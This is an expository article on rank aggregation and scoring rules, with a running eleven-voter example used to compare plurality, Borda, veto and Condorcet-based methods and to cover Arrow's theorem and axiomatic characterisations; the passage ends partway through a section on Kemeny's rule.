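# Scoring Rules, Rank Aggregation and the Measurement of Agreement

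## What does it mean to aggregate rankings?

Rank aggregation means combining several rankings of the same items into one collective result. Election officials do this when voters rank the candidates on a ballot, engineers do it when they merge the result lists of several search engines, and biologists do it when they combine ranked lists of genes. It is studied in social choice theory, which examines how a group can turn individual opinions into a collective decision. There are many procedures, and two sensible ones can produce opposite results from the same ballots.

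### Rankings, profiles and two ways of counting

An *issue* is one of the things that people rank. Merlin (2003), in *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules*, calls them "alternatives" and lists issues, decisions, proposals, candidates, allocations and policies as other names. A *ranking* puts all the issues in order from best to worst. Colley, Grandi and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Controlling Divisiveness in Rank Aggregation*, define a strict ranking as one that compares every pair of issues, never places both x above y and y above x, and places x above z whenever it places x above y and y above z. Strict rankings have no ties. Three issues have six possible strict rankings, and ten issues have more than 3.6 million.

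A *profile* is the list of every voter's ranking of the same issues. If it doesn't matter which voter holds which ranking, we only need to record how many voters hold each one. For example, eleven voters might rank three issues a, b and c, such as projects a city could fund. The ranking acb puts a first, c second and b last.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | abc |
| 3 | acb |
| 4 | bca |
| 2 | cba |

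Nobody holds either of the two remaining rankings, bac and cab.

One way to summarise this profile is to count how often each issue appears in each position.

| Issue | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| b | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| c | 2 | 7 | 2 |

Another way is to count, for each pair of issues, how many voters rank one above the other. These numbers are called the *pairwise counts*.

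| Pair | Prefer the first-named | Prefer the second-named |
|---|---|---|
| b against a | 6 | 5 |
| c against a | 6 | 5 |
| b against c | 6 | 5 |

Neither table can be worked out from the other. Suppose that one of the acb voters changes to abc, and one of the bca voters changes to cba. The first change adds a voter for b over c and the second removes one, so every pairwise count stays the same. But the position counts change, and b now has the fewest last places instead of c. Two sets of rankings can also have the same position counts but different pairwise counts. Three voters with the rankings abc, bca and cab put each issue once in each position, and so do three voters with acb, cba and bac. Yet two of the first three voters prefer a to b, while two of the second three prefer b to a. Much of the disagreement between aggregation rules comes from which of these counts each rule uses.

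A ranking also doesn't show how strongly a voter feels. One abc voter may barely distinguish a from b while another cares about little else, but the profile records them identically. Kenneth Arrow, the economist whose theorem comes up below, didn't think this mattered much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains that he held that even if people's preferences differ in strength, there is no meaningful way to say how strong one person's preference must be to offset another's. Not everyone accepts this, and the economist Amartya Sen later extended Arrow's framework to admit richer information. But rankings are relatively easy to collect, and most of the theory takes them as given and commonly assumes that people report them sincerely.

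### A winner, a collective ranking, or a number

An *aggregation rule* turns a profile into a collective result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that, on the standard definition, a rule is a mapping from inputs to outputs, regardless of the instructions used to compute them. Two different methods of counting are therefore the same rule if they give the same result for every profile.

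Eleven voters can distribute themselves over the six rankings of three issues in 4,368 ways, if we ignore who cast which ballot. A rule that also ignores this and names one winner must assign one of the three issues to each of these profiles, so the number of such rules has more than 2,000 digits. Nearly all of them are absurd (one names c the winner regardless of the ballots), so anyone who proposes a particular rule needs an argument for it.

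The word "result" can mean three different things. Some rules return a winner, or a set of winners if there is a tie. Merlin calls such a rule a "social choice correspondence". Others, which Merlin calls "social welfare functions", return a collective ranking of all the issues from best to worst. A *scoring function* returns a number for each issue. One simple scoring function counts first places, so in the running profile a scores 5, b scores 4 and c scores 2.

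Numbers yield a ranking, and a ranking yields a winner. Here the first-place counts give the ranking a, b, c, with a as winner. The counts cannot be recovered from the ranking or the winner, because counts of 9, 2 and 0 would have produced the same ranking and winner from a group with a very different spread of opinion. A number for each issue is therefore the most informative of the three outputs, but also the hardest to defend. Endriss (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Measuring Divisiveness of Proposals under Ranked Preferences*, draws the same distinction for functions that identify divisive issues, those that set groups of voters against one another. He separates functions that select the most divisive issues, functions that rank issues by divisiveness, and "index functions" that assign a value to each issue. He studies selection because a satisfactory index or ranking would immediately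 provide a selection, so any impossibility he proves for selection also holds for the other two. He adds that an index helps with statistics and charts, but that it can be hard to justify one specific value over another. The same caution applies to agreement, since a good argument that b should win does not by itself justify any particular number for b.

Endriss also points out that a voting rule and a function that selects divisive issues are the same type of mathematical object, since each takes a profile and returns a set of issues. But the best issues are not usually the most divisive ones, so a function that works well as a voting rule may be useless for finding divisions.

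Ties are unavoidable in some profiles. If three voters rank three issues abc, bca and cab, the issues are in symmetrical positions, so a rule that treats all voters alike and all issues alike must declare a three-way tie.

A *scoring rule*, a narrower term than scoring function, is an aggregation rule that assigns a fixed number of points to each ballot position, adds up each issue's points across all voters, and ranks the issues by their totals. Forecasters use the same term for unrelated formulas, such as the Brier score, that measure how well probability forecasts matched what later happened.

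### From Borda to the computer scientists

People noticed early that the voting procedure can decide the outcome. *Introduction to Computational Social Choice*, by Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, begins with a letter from the year 105 in which the Roman senator Pliny the Younger described a debate over the fate of some prisoners. Acquittal had more supporters than either banishment or death, but not a majority. Then a senator who wanted harsh punishment withdrew the death penalty proposal, its supporters switched to banishment, and acquittal lost. In the Middle Ages, the Catalan philosopher Ramon Llull proposed comparing candidates two at a time, and in the fifteenth century Nicolas Cusanus proposed a variant of the points method now named after Borda.

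Jean-Charles de Borda was a French engineer and a member of the Academy of Sciences in Paris. The Academy published his *Mémoire sur les Élections au Scrutin* in its volume for 1781, with a note that he had presented the idea in 1770 and that his observations were "very important and absolutely new". Borda criticized the usual practice of electing whoever has the most first places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* illustrates the problem with 21 voters who hold the same four rankings as the eleven voters above, in different numbers: 1 has abc, 7 have acb, 7 have bca and 6 have cba. Issue a leads with 8 first places, yet 13 of the 21 prefer b to a, and 13 prefer c to a. The running profile has the same problem in a milder form, since a has the most first places but loses to each rival by 6 to 5. To fix this, Borda proposed giving each candidate, on each ballot, one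 point for every candidate ranked below it.

His contemporary the Marquis de Condorcet wanted majorities to decide between each pair of candidates. This works well for the eleven voters, because majorities prefer b to c, c to a, and b to a, which gives the collective ranking bca. But Condorcet also found that the method can fail, and he published the reason in 1785. If two more voters join, one with the ranking abc and one with cab, then a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by 7 to 6. The majority preferences now form a cycle, even though each of the thirteen voters has a consistent ranking.

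Brandt and colleagues write of a lively dispute between the two men. But the historian Éric Brian warns that some writers have imagined a dialogue or controversy from little more than similar publication dates and membership in the same Academy. Whether or not the two men argued, their methods conflict, and that conflict is still unresolved.

For a long time the debate went on in this manner, with someone proposing a rule and someone else finding an embarrassing example. Arrow changed the question in 1951. He started from properties that a rule might be expected to have, and asked which rules have them all. His own list concerned rules that produce a collective ranking, with ties allowed:

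- The rule works for every possible profile.
- Its output is always a proper ordering and never a circle.
- If every voter prefers x to y, the collective ranking places x above y.
- The collective order of x and y depends only on how voters order x and y, and not on where they place some other issue z.
- No single voter's preferences always prevail.

Arrow's theorem is that with two or more voters and three or more issues, no rule has all five properties.

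The fourth property, which Arrow called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the one that familiar rules most often fail. Ranking the issues in the running example by first places gives the order a, b, c, with a ahead of b by 5 to 4. If the two cba voters change their ballots to bca, b overtakes a by 6 to 5, even though no voter has changed their preference between a and b. Borda's method also fails this condition on other profiles. Pairwise majority voting satisfies it, because a contest between two issues depends only on how voters rank those two, but it doesn't always produce an ordering, as the thirteen voters showed. The old disagreement between Borda and Condorcet therefore became, in effect, a choice of which condition to give up.

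The political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem to show that government by "the will of the people" is an incoherent idea. Others reply that no one should have demanded all the conditions, and Arrow himself recognised that satisfying every one of them is sometimes undesirable. The mathematician H. Peyton Young, whom Merlin quotes, complained in 1975 that the result "leaves open the problem of defining what can be done". Much later work addresses this problem by finding lists of properties that only one rule, or one family of rules, satisfies.

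Computer scientists began studying voting rules in the late 1980s. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick showed that computational difficulty can protect an election by making it hard for a dishonest voter to work out which false vote would help them. They also showed that some rules are so hard to compute that nobody could use them in a large election. The first workshop under the name "computational social choice" met in Amsterdam in 2006. Brandt and colleagues see a practical advantage in newer applications, such as group recommendations and information retrieval, because the designer of a low-stakes online service can switch rules at will, whereas changing a country's voting system is difficult.

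### What "most agreed upon" leaves open

Services that report public opinion now have the same freedom. During the Chilean protests of 2019–20, César Hidalgo and Carlos Navarrete ran an application that gathered 7.4 million pairwise comparisons of proposals for a new constitution. Grandi reports in *How Divisive Is an Alternative in a Profile of Rankings?* that users could see one ranking of the proposals by agreement and another by divisiveness. Agreement was measured by the Borda score. This was a reasonable choice, but social choice theory offers, in Grandi's words, "countless methods" for defining the winning or most agreed-upon issue.

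The issue the eleven voters most agree on depends on what agreement means. If it means enthusiasm, the answer is a, which more voters put first than any other issue. If it means majority support, the answer is b, because a majority prefers b to a and a majority prefers b to c. If it means the absence of strong objection, the answer is c, which only two voters put last, against three for b and six for a. Such differences are not peculiar to this example. Saari (1999) developed a theory of all the ways in which position-based and pairwise results can diverge when there are three issues.

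The phrase "most agreed upon" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a rule, and any measure that uses the phrase depends on that rule. Colley and colleagues make the scoring function an adjustable part of their measures of divisiveness, so that analysts can measure division with the same function they used to measure agreement. This makes the two measures consistent with each other, but whether the function is a good one depends on what it counts.

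## How does a scoring rule decide what is most agreed upon?

A scoring rule counts positions and nothing else. To define one, we choose a *scoring vector*, a list of points s₁, s₂, …, sₘ for the m positions on a ballot. The points never increase from one position to the next, and first place earns more than last place. If vₖ(x) is the number of voters who put issue x in position k, the total for x is

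total(x) = s₁·v₁(x) + s₂·v₂(x) + … + sₘ·vₘ(x)

and the rule ranks the issues by their totals.

*Plurality* gives one point for first place and nothing for any other position. *Veto*, also called antiplurality, gives one point for every position except the last, so the winner is the issue with the fewest last places. The *Borda count* has the vector (m − 1, m − 2, …, 1, 0). For the eleven voters, these rules give the following totals.

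| Rule | Vector | a | b | c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | (1, 0, 0) | 5 | 4 | 2 | abc |
| Borda | (2, 1, 0) | 10 | 12 | 11 | bca |
| Veto | (1, 1, 0) | 5 | 8 | 9 | cba |

Each rule has a different winner. The veto ranking is the reverse of the plurality ranking because the issues with more first places also have more last places.

### Different points, same rule

Different scoring vectors can define the same rule. In *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules*, Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters (2022) write veto as a penalty of one point for last place and zero for everything else. With three issues that is (0, 0, −1), which is (1, 1, 0) with 1 subtracted from every entry. Every ballot contains every issue exactly once, so adding a constant β to each position adds β times the number of voters to every total and leaves the ranking unchanged. Multiplying the vector by a positive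 number α multiplies every total by α, which also preserves their order. Conversely, Llamazares and Peña note in *Scoring rules and social choice properties* that two vectors give the same ranking on every profile only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

The totals do change, which matters when reporting them. Under (2, 1, 0), b's Borda total is 20% higher than a's. Under (3, 2, 1), which is the same rule, the totals for a, b and c are 21, 23 and 22, and b's lead over a shrinks to under 10%. So saying that b has "20% more support" makes no sense unless we first fix a scale. The usual way is to give last place zero points and divide each Borda total by the largest total possible, which is the number of voters times m − 1. Here that is 22, so a scores 0.45, b scores 0.55 and c scores 0.50. Each score is the share of comparisons with other issues that the issue wins.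 For example, each voter compares b with two other issues, making 22 comparisons, and b comes out ahead in 12 of them. The average score over all issues is always one half.

### The gaps between positions

Since constants and multiples don't matter, what distinguishes one vector from another is the relative size of the gaps between neighbouring positions. Llamazares and Peña show this by rewriting the total. Let Vₖ(x) be the number of voters who put x among their top k issues. Then

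total(x) = (s₁ − s₂)·V₁(x) + (s₂ − s₃)·V₂(x) + … + (sₘ₋₁ − sₘ)·Vₘ₋₁(x) + a constant.

Every scoring rule is therefore a sum of top-k counts weighted by the gaps. An issue wins under every scoring rule, perhaps in a tie, exactly when no rival beats it on any of these counts. No issue in the running profile meets this condition, because a has the highest top-one count (5, against 4 for b and 2 for c) and c has the highest top-two count (9, against 8 for b and 5 for a).

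The *k-approval* rule gives one point to each of a voter's top k issues and nothing to the rest, so the only gap in score is between places k and k + 1. Plurality is the case k = 1 and veto is the case k = m − 1. Somebody has to choose k, and the choice can change the winner. In an example from Colgate University lecture slides, fifteen voters rank five candidates, A to E. A wins when k = 1, B when k = 2, C when k = 3 and D when k = 4, while E wins under Borda. D wins when k = 4 because nobody ranks it last, but it has the lowest Borda total.

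In the Borda count, moving up one place is worth one point anywhere on the ballot. It is debatable whether this represents voters' opinions fairly, because someone who ranks thirty proposals may have a strong view about the first two and only a vague idea of how the fifteenth compares with the sixteenth.

The *Dowdall* vector, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, puts much more weight near the top. Desmond Dowdall, Nauru's Secretary for Justice, devised it in 1971, and Nauru uses it to elect its parliament. The half-point gap between first and second place is larger than the gap between second and last, however many candidates there are.

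Motor racing uses scoring vectors in which points drop sharply between the top places and more gradually below them. *A comparative study of scoring systems by simulations* (Csató, 2021) lists the four that Formula One has used since 1961.

| Seasons | Points from first place down |
|---|---|
| 1961–90 | 9, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| 1991–2002 | 10, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| 2003–09 | 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| From 2010 | 25, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, 1 |

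Drivers who finish below the listed places score nothing, so the rule does not distinguish among them. The 2003 change, which raised second place from 6 points to 8, followed a season in which Michael Schumacher secured the title with six of the seventeen races still to run. Smaller gaps between places make such an early title win less likely, but they can also produce a champion who never wins a race. In the 1999 125cc motorcycle championship, where a win earned 25 points and second place earned 20, Emilio Alzamora took the title by 227 points to 226 without winning a race, while the riders in second and third had won five each. Sports organisers choose points partly to keep spectators interested. A service that measures public opinion does not have that reason, so it needs a different one for the gaps it chooses.

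In *How should we score athletes and candidates*, Kondratev, Ianovski and Nesterov (2019) looked for vectors that keep the other competitors in the same order when someone who won every race is disqualified. It seems that the order should stay the same, but under many vectors it doesn't. In the women's individual biathlon of 2013/14, Gabriela Soukalová won both races. Nadezhda Skardino came seventh twice and scored 72, while Franziska Hildebrand came thirteenth and fourth and scored 71. If we remove Soukalová, everyone else moves up one place. Skardino then has 76 points and Hildebrand has 77, because moving from fourth to third is worth more than the other moves.

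For the ranking of the other issues to stay the same when an issue that everyone puts first or last is removed, the gaps between scores must form a geometric sequence. Suppose there are four issues, and last place earns 0, the next place 1, the place above that 1 + p, and first place x. Removing an issue that everyone puts first leaves the scores 0, 1 and 1 + p. Removing one that everyone puts last leaves 1, 1 + p and x. Both sets must give the same rule for three issues, so the second must be a stretched and shifted copy of the first. Each gap is therefore p times the gap below it, which makes x equal to 1 + p + p².

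This gives a single family of rules, with Borda at p = 1. As p grows, the rule approaches plurality with ties broken by second places, then third places, and so on. As p falls towards zero, it approaches veto with similar tie-breaking. In the running profile, a wins if p is above 3, b wins if p is between 1/2 and 3, and c wins if p is below 1/2.

### Where the winner changes

With three issues, we can shift and stretch any scoring vector into the form (1, t, 0), where t is between 0 and 1. The number t is the value of a second place as a share of the value of a first place. For the eleven voters, the totals are

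- a: 5
- b: 4 + 4t
- c: 2 + 7t

Each issue's total is a linear function of t, with a slope equal to its number of second places. Issue a has no second places, so its total is constant. Issues a and b tie at t = 1/4, a and c tie at t = 3/7, and b and c tie at t = 2/3. So a wins when t is below 1/4, b wins when t is between 1/4 and 2/3, and c wins when t is above 2/3.

The vectors from the last few paragraphs fall at very different points on this line. The table below uses Formula One's points for the first three places.

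| Vector | t | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0 | abc |
| Dowdall | 1/4 | a and b tied, then c |
| Formula One from 2010 | 3/10 | bac |
| Formula One 1991–2002 | 1/3 | bac |
| Formula One 1961–90 | 2/5 | bac |
| Formula One 2003–09 | 1/2 | bca |
| Borda | 1/2 | bca |
| Veto | 1 | cba |

The mathematician Donald Saari calls the line of totals the "procedure line". His paper *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes* (1999) also explains why the results differ, and the running profile illustrates this. Two voters hold abc and two hold its reverse, cba. Three hold acb and four hold its reverse, bca. Ten of the eleven voters therefore form five pairs of opposites, with one bca voter left over.

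Under the Borda count, two opposite ballots together give every issue two points, so they cancel. The five pairs give each issue 10 points, and the remaining ballot adds 2 for b and 1 for c, which produces totals of 12 for b, 11 for c and 10 for a. Under any other value of t, opposite ballots don't cancel. Plurality favours the issues at the two ends of such a pair, so the ballots abc and cba give a point each to a and c and nothing to b. Veto favours the issue in the middle, so the same ballots give two points to b and one each to a and c. When scoring rules rank three issues differently, the difference therefore comes from how they count voters who hold opposite opinions.

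### How many rankings can one profile produce?

As t moves from 0 to 1, the running profile produces four strict rankings (abc, bac, bca and cba), and three more with ties at the crossing points. Saari (2008), in *Mathematics and Voting*, uses the same eleven ballots, with b and c exchanged, to introduce a general result. If there are m issues, and we keep the ballots fixed and vary only the scoring vector, the largest possible number of different strict rankings is

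m! − (m − 1)!

which is the same as (m − 1)·(m − 1)!. Some profiles reach this number, and for every smaller number down to one there is a profile that produces exactly that many. With four or more issues, there are even profiles in which every issue takes every place from first to last under some vector.

The formula gives 4 for three issues. For ten issues it gives 3,265,920, which is nine tenths of all possible strict rankings. For the sixteen candidates in the first round of the 2002 French presidential election, it gives more than 19 trillion. Saari developed the underlying geometry in a 1991 paper, *Millions of Election Outcomes from a Single Profile*. His 1999 paper gives over 84 million for ten candidates, but this must include rankings with ties, since ten candidates have only about 3.6 million strict rankings.

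Anderson, Camara and Pike (2019), in *Positional Voting and Doubly Stochastic Matrices*, prove the same bound with more elementary tools. They first show that, after subtracting the average so that the totals sum to zero, all the totals reachable from one profile lie on one side of a plane through the origin. Then they sort the rankings into groups whose members are rotations of one another, such as abc, bca and cab. There are (m − 1)! such groups, and at least one ranking in each group lies entirely on the wrong side of the plane, so no vector can produce it. For the eleven voters, the two impossible rankings are cab, from the group above, and acb, from the other group, and both put b last. Anderson and colleagues also construct profiles that reach the bound, and in these too the only impossible rankings are those that put one particular issue last.

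The same paper describes how a "nefarious election official" who has seen the ballots could choose a scoring vector to get a particular result. The official works out each candidate's top-k counts, looks for a weighted average of them that puts the candidates in the desired order, and uses those weights as the gaps between successive scores in the vector. In an example with 38 voters and four candidates, plurality elects candidate 4 and Borda elects candidate 3, who has no first places but 31 second places. The official can elect candidate 2 with the vector (1, 0.4, 0.2, 0). No scoring vector can elect candidate 1, whose top-k counts of 5, 12 and 20 are all below candidate 2's counts of 16, 16 and 31. An organisation that wants its results to be credible should therefore choose its vector before it sees the data.

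These results show what is possible, but a profile that yields millions of rankings could be very rare. For three candidates, Saari and Maria Tataru calculated how often the choice of scoring vector changes the ranking in a large, close election, where each of the six rankings has equal support on average. In 31% of cases, every scoring vector gives the same ranking. In 44%, different vectors give three rankings (two strict ones and the tie between them), in 19% they give five, and in 6% they give seven. The profile in the running example is of the rarest type. The vector can therefore change the ranking in 69% of cases, but it changes the winner less often, because a different ranking can have the same winner.

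### Three ways to get a ranking from scores

Even after we choose a vector, there is more than one way to use it. Boehmer and colleagues compare three:

- **Sort once:** calculate the totals and rank the issues by them.
- **Remove the winner:** put the issue with the highest total at the top, delete it from every ballot, recalculate, and put the new winner second, and so on.
- **Remove the loser:** put the issue with the lowest total at the bottom, delete it, recalculate, and put the new loser second to last, and so on.

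Removing the loser is an old idea. It gives instant-runoff voting, which Australia uses, when combined with plurality scores, Coombs' method with veto scores, and Baldwin's method with Borda scores. Boehmer and colleagues found no earlier formal study of removing the winner. In a poster on the same work, Bredereck, Boehmer and Peters suggest removing winners to decide the order in which to make job offers. The method suits this use because an employer needs a second choice only when the first is no longer available.

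The three methods can disagree on a small profile. Suppose three voters rank the issues abc, two rank them bca and two rank them cba. The plurality totals are 3 for a, 2 for b and 2 for c. Sorting once by these totals puts a first and leaves b and c tied. If we repeatedly remove the winner, a again comes first, and five of the seven voters prefer b to c, so the ranking is abc. If we repeatedly remove the loser, we must first break the tie between b and c. Removing c leaves b ahead of a by 4 to 3 and gives bac, while removing b leaves c ahead of a by 4 to 3 and gives cab. Issue a is therefore first under two of the methods and second under the third, whichever way we break the tie.

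For the eleven voters, the results are as follows.

| Method | Plurality | Borda | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort once | abc | bca | cba |
| Remove the winner | abc | bca | cba |
| Remove the loser | bac | bca | bca |

Removing the loser makes b the winner with all three vectors. When only two issues remain, each of these rules is a simple majority vote, and b beats either rival by 6 to 5. The other two methods put the winner of the first count at the top, so the vectors still produce different winners.

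To see how much the methods differ on larger profiles, Boehmer and colleagues generated artificial ballots for 100 voters and 10 candidates. They used the Mallows model, which starts from a central ranking and makes a ballot less likely the more pairs of candidates it orders differently from that ranking. The noise level ranges from 0, where every ballot copies the central ranking, to 1, where all rankings are equally likely. At 0.5, the average ballot disagrees with the central ranking on a quarter of the pairs. They generated 10,000 profiles at each of eleven noise levels and measured the difference between two results as the share of the 45 candidate pairs ordered differently.

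With plurality scores, sorting once and removing the loser gave similar rankings, while removing the winner gave a very different one. This is partly because of tie-breaking. When the voters mostly agree, they put the same few candidates first, and most of the others get no first places. The first two methods then order the weaker candidates by a random tie-break, and the experiment used the same tie-break for both, which made their rankings more alike. Removing the winner avoids this problem because other candidates move up into first place, where plurality can count them. With Borda scores, all three methods gave similar results.

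Boehmer and colleagues also compared each result with the Kemeny ranking, which disagrees with the ballots on the fewest pairs in total. Among the plurality methods, removing the winner came closest at every noise level, followed by removing the loser and then sorting once. At a noise level of 0.5, removing the winner gave an average distance of 0.004 from the Kemeny ranking, or a difference of about one pair in every five or six profiles. All three Borda methods were also close, with distances rising from 0 with no noise to around 0.1 with pure noise. But the Kemeny ranking depends on pairwise counts, so someone who believes that first places are the best evidence of support has no reason to accept it as the standard.

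The plurality methods did much worse in a second experiment, in which voters and candidates were random points on a line and each voter ranked the candidates by distance. Sorting once and removing the loser were each 0.43 from the Kemeny ranking, compared with an average of 0.5 between two random rankings. Removing the winner did better, at 0.27. In the Mallows experiments, adding candidates mostly moved the Borda methods closer to the Kemeny ranking but moved the plurality methods further away, because the same number of first places was split among more candidates. This is a serious drawback when ranking dozens of proposals by counting first places.

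With veto scores, the pattern reversed, and removing the loser came closest to the Kemeny ranking. Boehmer and colleagues also tried a rule halfway between plurality and veto, which gives one point to each candidate in the top half of a ballot. All three methods based on this rule came closer to the Kemeny ranking than any method based on plurality or veto, even though it only requires each voter to divide the candidates into a better half and a worse half.

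## What arguments favour Borda, other scoring rules or majority-based rules?

Judging a rule by its distance from the Kemeny ranking makes sense only if pairwise counts are good evidence of what a group wants. Condorcet thought they were, and several rules build on his idea.

A *Condorcet winner* is an issue that beats every other issue in pairwise majority votes. For the eleven voters, b is the Condorcet winner, beating a and c by 6 to 5 each. A *Condorcet loser* loses to every other issue. Here it is a, the issue with the most first places. When majorities form a cycle, there may be no Condorcet winner, so a majority-based rule also has to cover that case.

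The *Copeland score* of an issue is the number of other issues that it beats by majority. Here b scores 2, c scores 1 and a scores 0. The score does not depend on the size of each majority. In the cycle of thirteen voters described earlier, every issue beats one other, so all three tie.

The *Kemeny ranking* also uses the sizes of the pairwise majorities. The *swap distance* between two rankings is the number of pairs that they order differently, and a Kemeny ranking has the smallest total swap distance to the voters' rankings. We can calculate this total for any proposed ranking by counting the voters who disagree with its order of each pair and adding up the counts.

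| Ranking | Disagree on a and b | Disagree on a and c | Disagree on b and c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bca | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| bac | 5 | 6 | 5 | 16 |
| cba | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| abc | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 |
| cab | 6 | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| acb | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |

The Kemeny ranking is bca, which follows the majority on every pair. This always happens when the majorities are all strict and form no cycle. When they form a cycle, any ranking must go against at least one majority, and Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking with the fewest disagreements, counted over every voter and every pair. For the thirteen voters, where each majority is 7 to 6, the rankings abc, bca and cab tie with 19 disagreements each.

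### Why Borda is a special case

Borda is a scoring rule, but we can also calculate it from the pairwise counts, because each point on a ballot is a vote for one issue over another. Issue b gets 6 votes over a and 6 over c, so its Borda score is 12. Similarly, c gets 6 + 5 = 11 and a gets 5 + 5 = 10.

Merlin reports, from work by Smith and by Fishburn and Gehrlein, that no scoring vector essentially different from Borda's has this property. To see why, take one ballot with issue x directly above issue y and another with y directly above x, and swap the two issues on both. Every pairwise count stays the same, but x loses the gap in points between two neighbouring positions on the first ballot and gains the gap between two neighbouring positions on the second. Its total therefore changes unless the two gaps are equal. The same argument applies to any two gaps, so they must all be equal, which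 makes the rule the Borda count.

When people compare two proposals at a time, as in the Chilean application, their answers can be used to estimate Borda scores but not how many people would put a proposal first.

Borda's link to pairwise counts also ensures that it never elects a Condorcet loser, and it is the only scoring rule with this property. Borda scores, as shares of the largest possible total, always average one half. A Condorcet loser gets less than half the votes in each of its pairwise contests, so its score is below average and some other issue must beat it. By contrast, for the eleven voters, any scoring vector (1, t, 0) with t below 1/4 elects a, the Condorcet loser. Merlin notes, however, that a Condorcet loser can come second in the Borda ranking, and that a Condorcet winner can come next to last.

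More rules pass the weaker test of never electing an *absolute loser*. This is an issue that more than half the voters put last, as six of the eleven do with a. Llamazares and Peña show that a scoring rule whose points run from 1 down to 0 passes this test if and only if the points add up to at least m/2. With three issues, t must be at least 1/2. Formula One's current points, rescaled to run from 1 down to 0, add up to 4.04. With 22 drivers in 2013, the total would have had to be at least 11, so in principle a driver who came last in most races could have won the title.

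### Condorcet's 81 voters

Borda avoids electing Condorcet losers, but no scoring rule, including Borda, always elects the Condorcet winner. Condorcet's 1785 example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through, has 81 voters.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30 | abc |
| 1 | acb |
| 29 | bac |
| 10 | bca |
| 10 | cab |
| 1 | cba |

Issue a beats b by 41 to 40 and beats c by 60 to 21, so it is the Condorcet winner. It has 31 first places and 39 second places, while b has 39 first places and 31 second places. Under the vector (1, t, 0) the totals are

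- a: 31 + 39t
- b: 39 + 31t

and b leads by 8(1 − t). A scoring rule could put a ahead of b only by giving more points for second place than for first. At t = 1, which is veto, a and b tie with 70 points each. For an outright failure of veto we can go back to the eleven voters, where it elects c although b is the Condorcet winner.

The Condorcet winner can rank much lower when there are more issues. Peter Fishburn proved in 1974 that for any m ≥ 3 issues, there is a profile in which at least m − 2 issues outscore the Condorcet winner under every scoring rule. With ten issues, the Condorcet winner can therefore come ninth.

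Many people take this as a decisive objection to scoring rules. A Condorcet winner would defeat any challenger in a head-to-head vote, so if a group chooses anything else, a majority would rather switch to the Condorcet winner. Saari replies that the majority for a in this example is an illusion. He divides the voters into three groups.

| Group | Ballots | Prefer a to b | Prefer b to a |
|---|---|---|---|
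| Cycle | 10 each of abc, bca, cab | 20 | 10 |
| Opposite cycle | 1 each of acb, cba, bac | 1 | 2 |
| Everyone else | 20 abc, 28 bac | 20 | 28 |

The three issues are in symmetrical positions within each cycle, so Saari argues that these ballots should cancel out. The remaining 48 voters all put c last and prefer b to a by 28 to 20, so a's one-vote majority over b comes from the cycles.

This is a strong argument for choosing the best of three issues, but it is less convincing for deciding whether the group prefers a to b. Twenty of the thirty voters in the larger cycle prefer a to b, and it isn't obvious why their opinions about c should cancel that preference. Balinski and Laraki proved that no rule that always elects the Condorcet winner can also ignore cycles in the way Saari wants.

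### What the axioms single out

Rather than trade examples, we can ask which rules satisfy some reasonable list of conditions. John Smith in 1973 and Young in 1975 found such a list for scoring rules. It has four axioms:

- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference who casts which ballot.
- **Neutrality:** if we exchange two issues on every ballot, they trade places in the result.
- **Reinforcement:** if two separate groups have some winners in common, those common winners are exactly the winners when we pool the groups.
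- **Continuity:** if one group elects x and another elects y, then enough copies of the first group will outweigh the second.

A rule satisfies all four if and only if it is a scoring rule. (The axioms don't guarantee that the points decrease down the ballot, which takes a further condition.)

Reinforcement makes the result a sum of points, as Merlin's account of the proof shows. If x and y appear equally often in every position, they tie. Anonymity and neutrality imply this for certain small symmetrical sets of ballots, and reinforcement extends it to every such profile, since we can build them all from those sets. So when we compare x with y, only the differences between their position counts matter. Reinforcement also means that if x beats y in two profiles, x beats y in any mixture of them. The profiles where x beats y therefore form a convex region, as do those where y beats x. A flat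 boundary separates the two regions, and its coefficients are the points for each position.

Continuity excludes scoring rules that use a second scoring rule to break ties. Suppose we count first places and break ties by second places. Two voters with the rankings abc and bca give a and b one first place each, and b wins the tie-break. Adding a third voter with the ranking acb makes a the winner. a then stays one first place ahead however many copies of the first two voters we add, whereas continuity requires b to win once there are enough copies.

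*Axiomatic derivation of scoring rules without the ordering assumption* (Myerson, 1995) drops the requirement that ballots be rankings. Reinforcement, neutrality and a version of continuity still lead to a scoring rule, so the argument for adding up points doesn't depend on the form of the ballot.

It also doesn't determine which points to use. Young had already found a separate set of axioms for Borda in 1974: neutrality, reinforcement, *faithfulness* and *cancellation*. Faithfulness means that a lone voter's first choice wins. Cancellation means that if every pair of issues is tied, then all the issues tie. The argument for Borda depends mostly on cancellation, which requires a three-way tie for two opposite ballots such as abc and cba. Borda is the only scoring rule that produces one.

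A supporter of veto, which elects b here, can reasonably reply that the two voters do agree on something, because neither puts b last. If "most agreed upon" means that nobody strongly objects, b is a better answer than a tie, and to require cancellation is simply to assume that it isn't.

Axioms can also support plurality. It is the only scoring rule that always elects an issue that more than half the voters put first, and the only one whose winners never change when we delete an issue that every voter ranks below some other issue. Both properties are sensible to want, so the axiomatic approach doesn't provide a neutral way to choose among scoring rules, but it does show what a person has to believe in order to prefer one of them.

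### How Kemeny keeps reinforcement

Under reinforcement, a proposal that wins in every region also wins nationally, which is attractive to anyone who reports results at both levels. No rule that always elects the Condorcet winner can satisfy reinforcement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a short proof with two districts.

| District | Ballots |
|---|---|
| North | 2 abc, 2 bca, 2 cab |
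| South | 1 abc, 2 bac |

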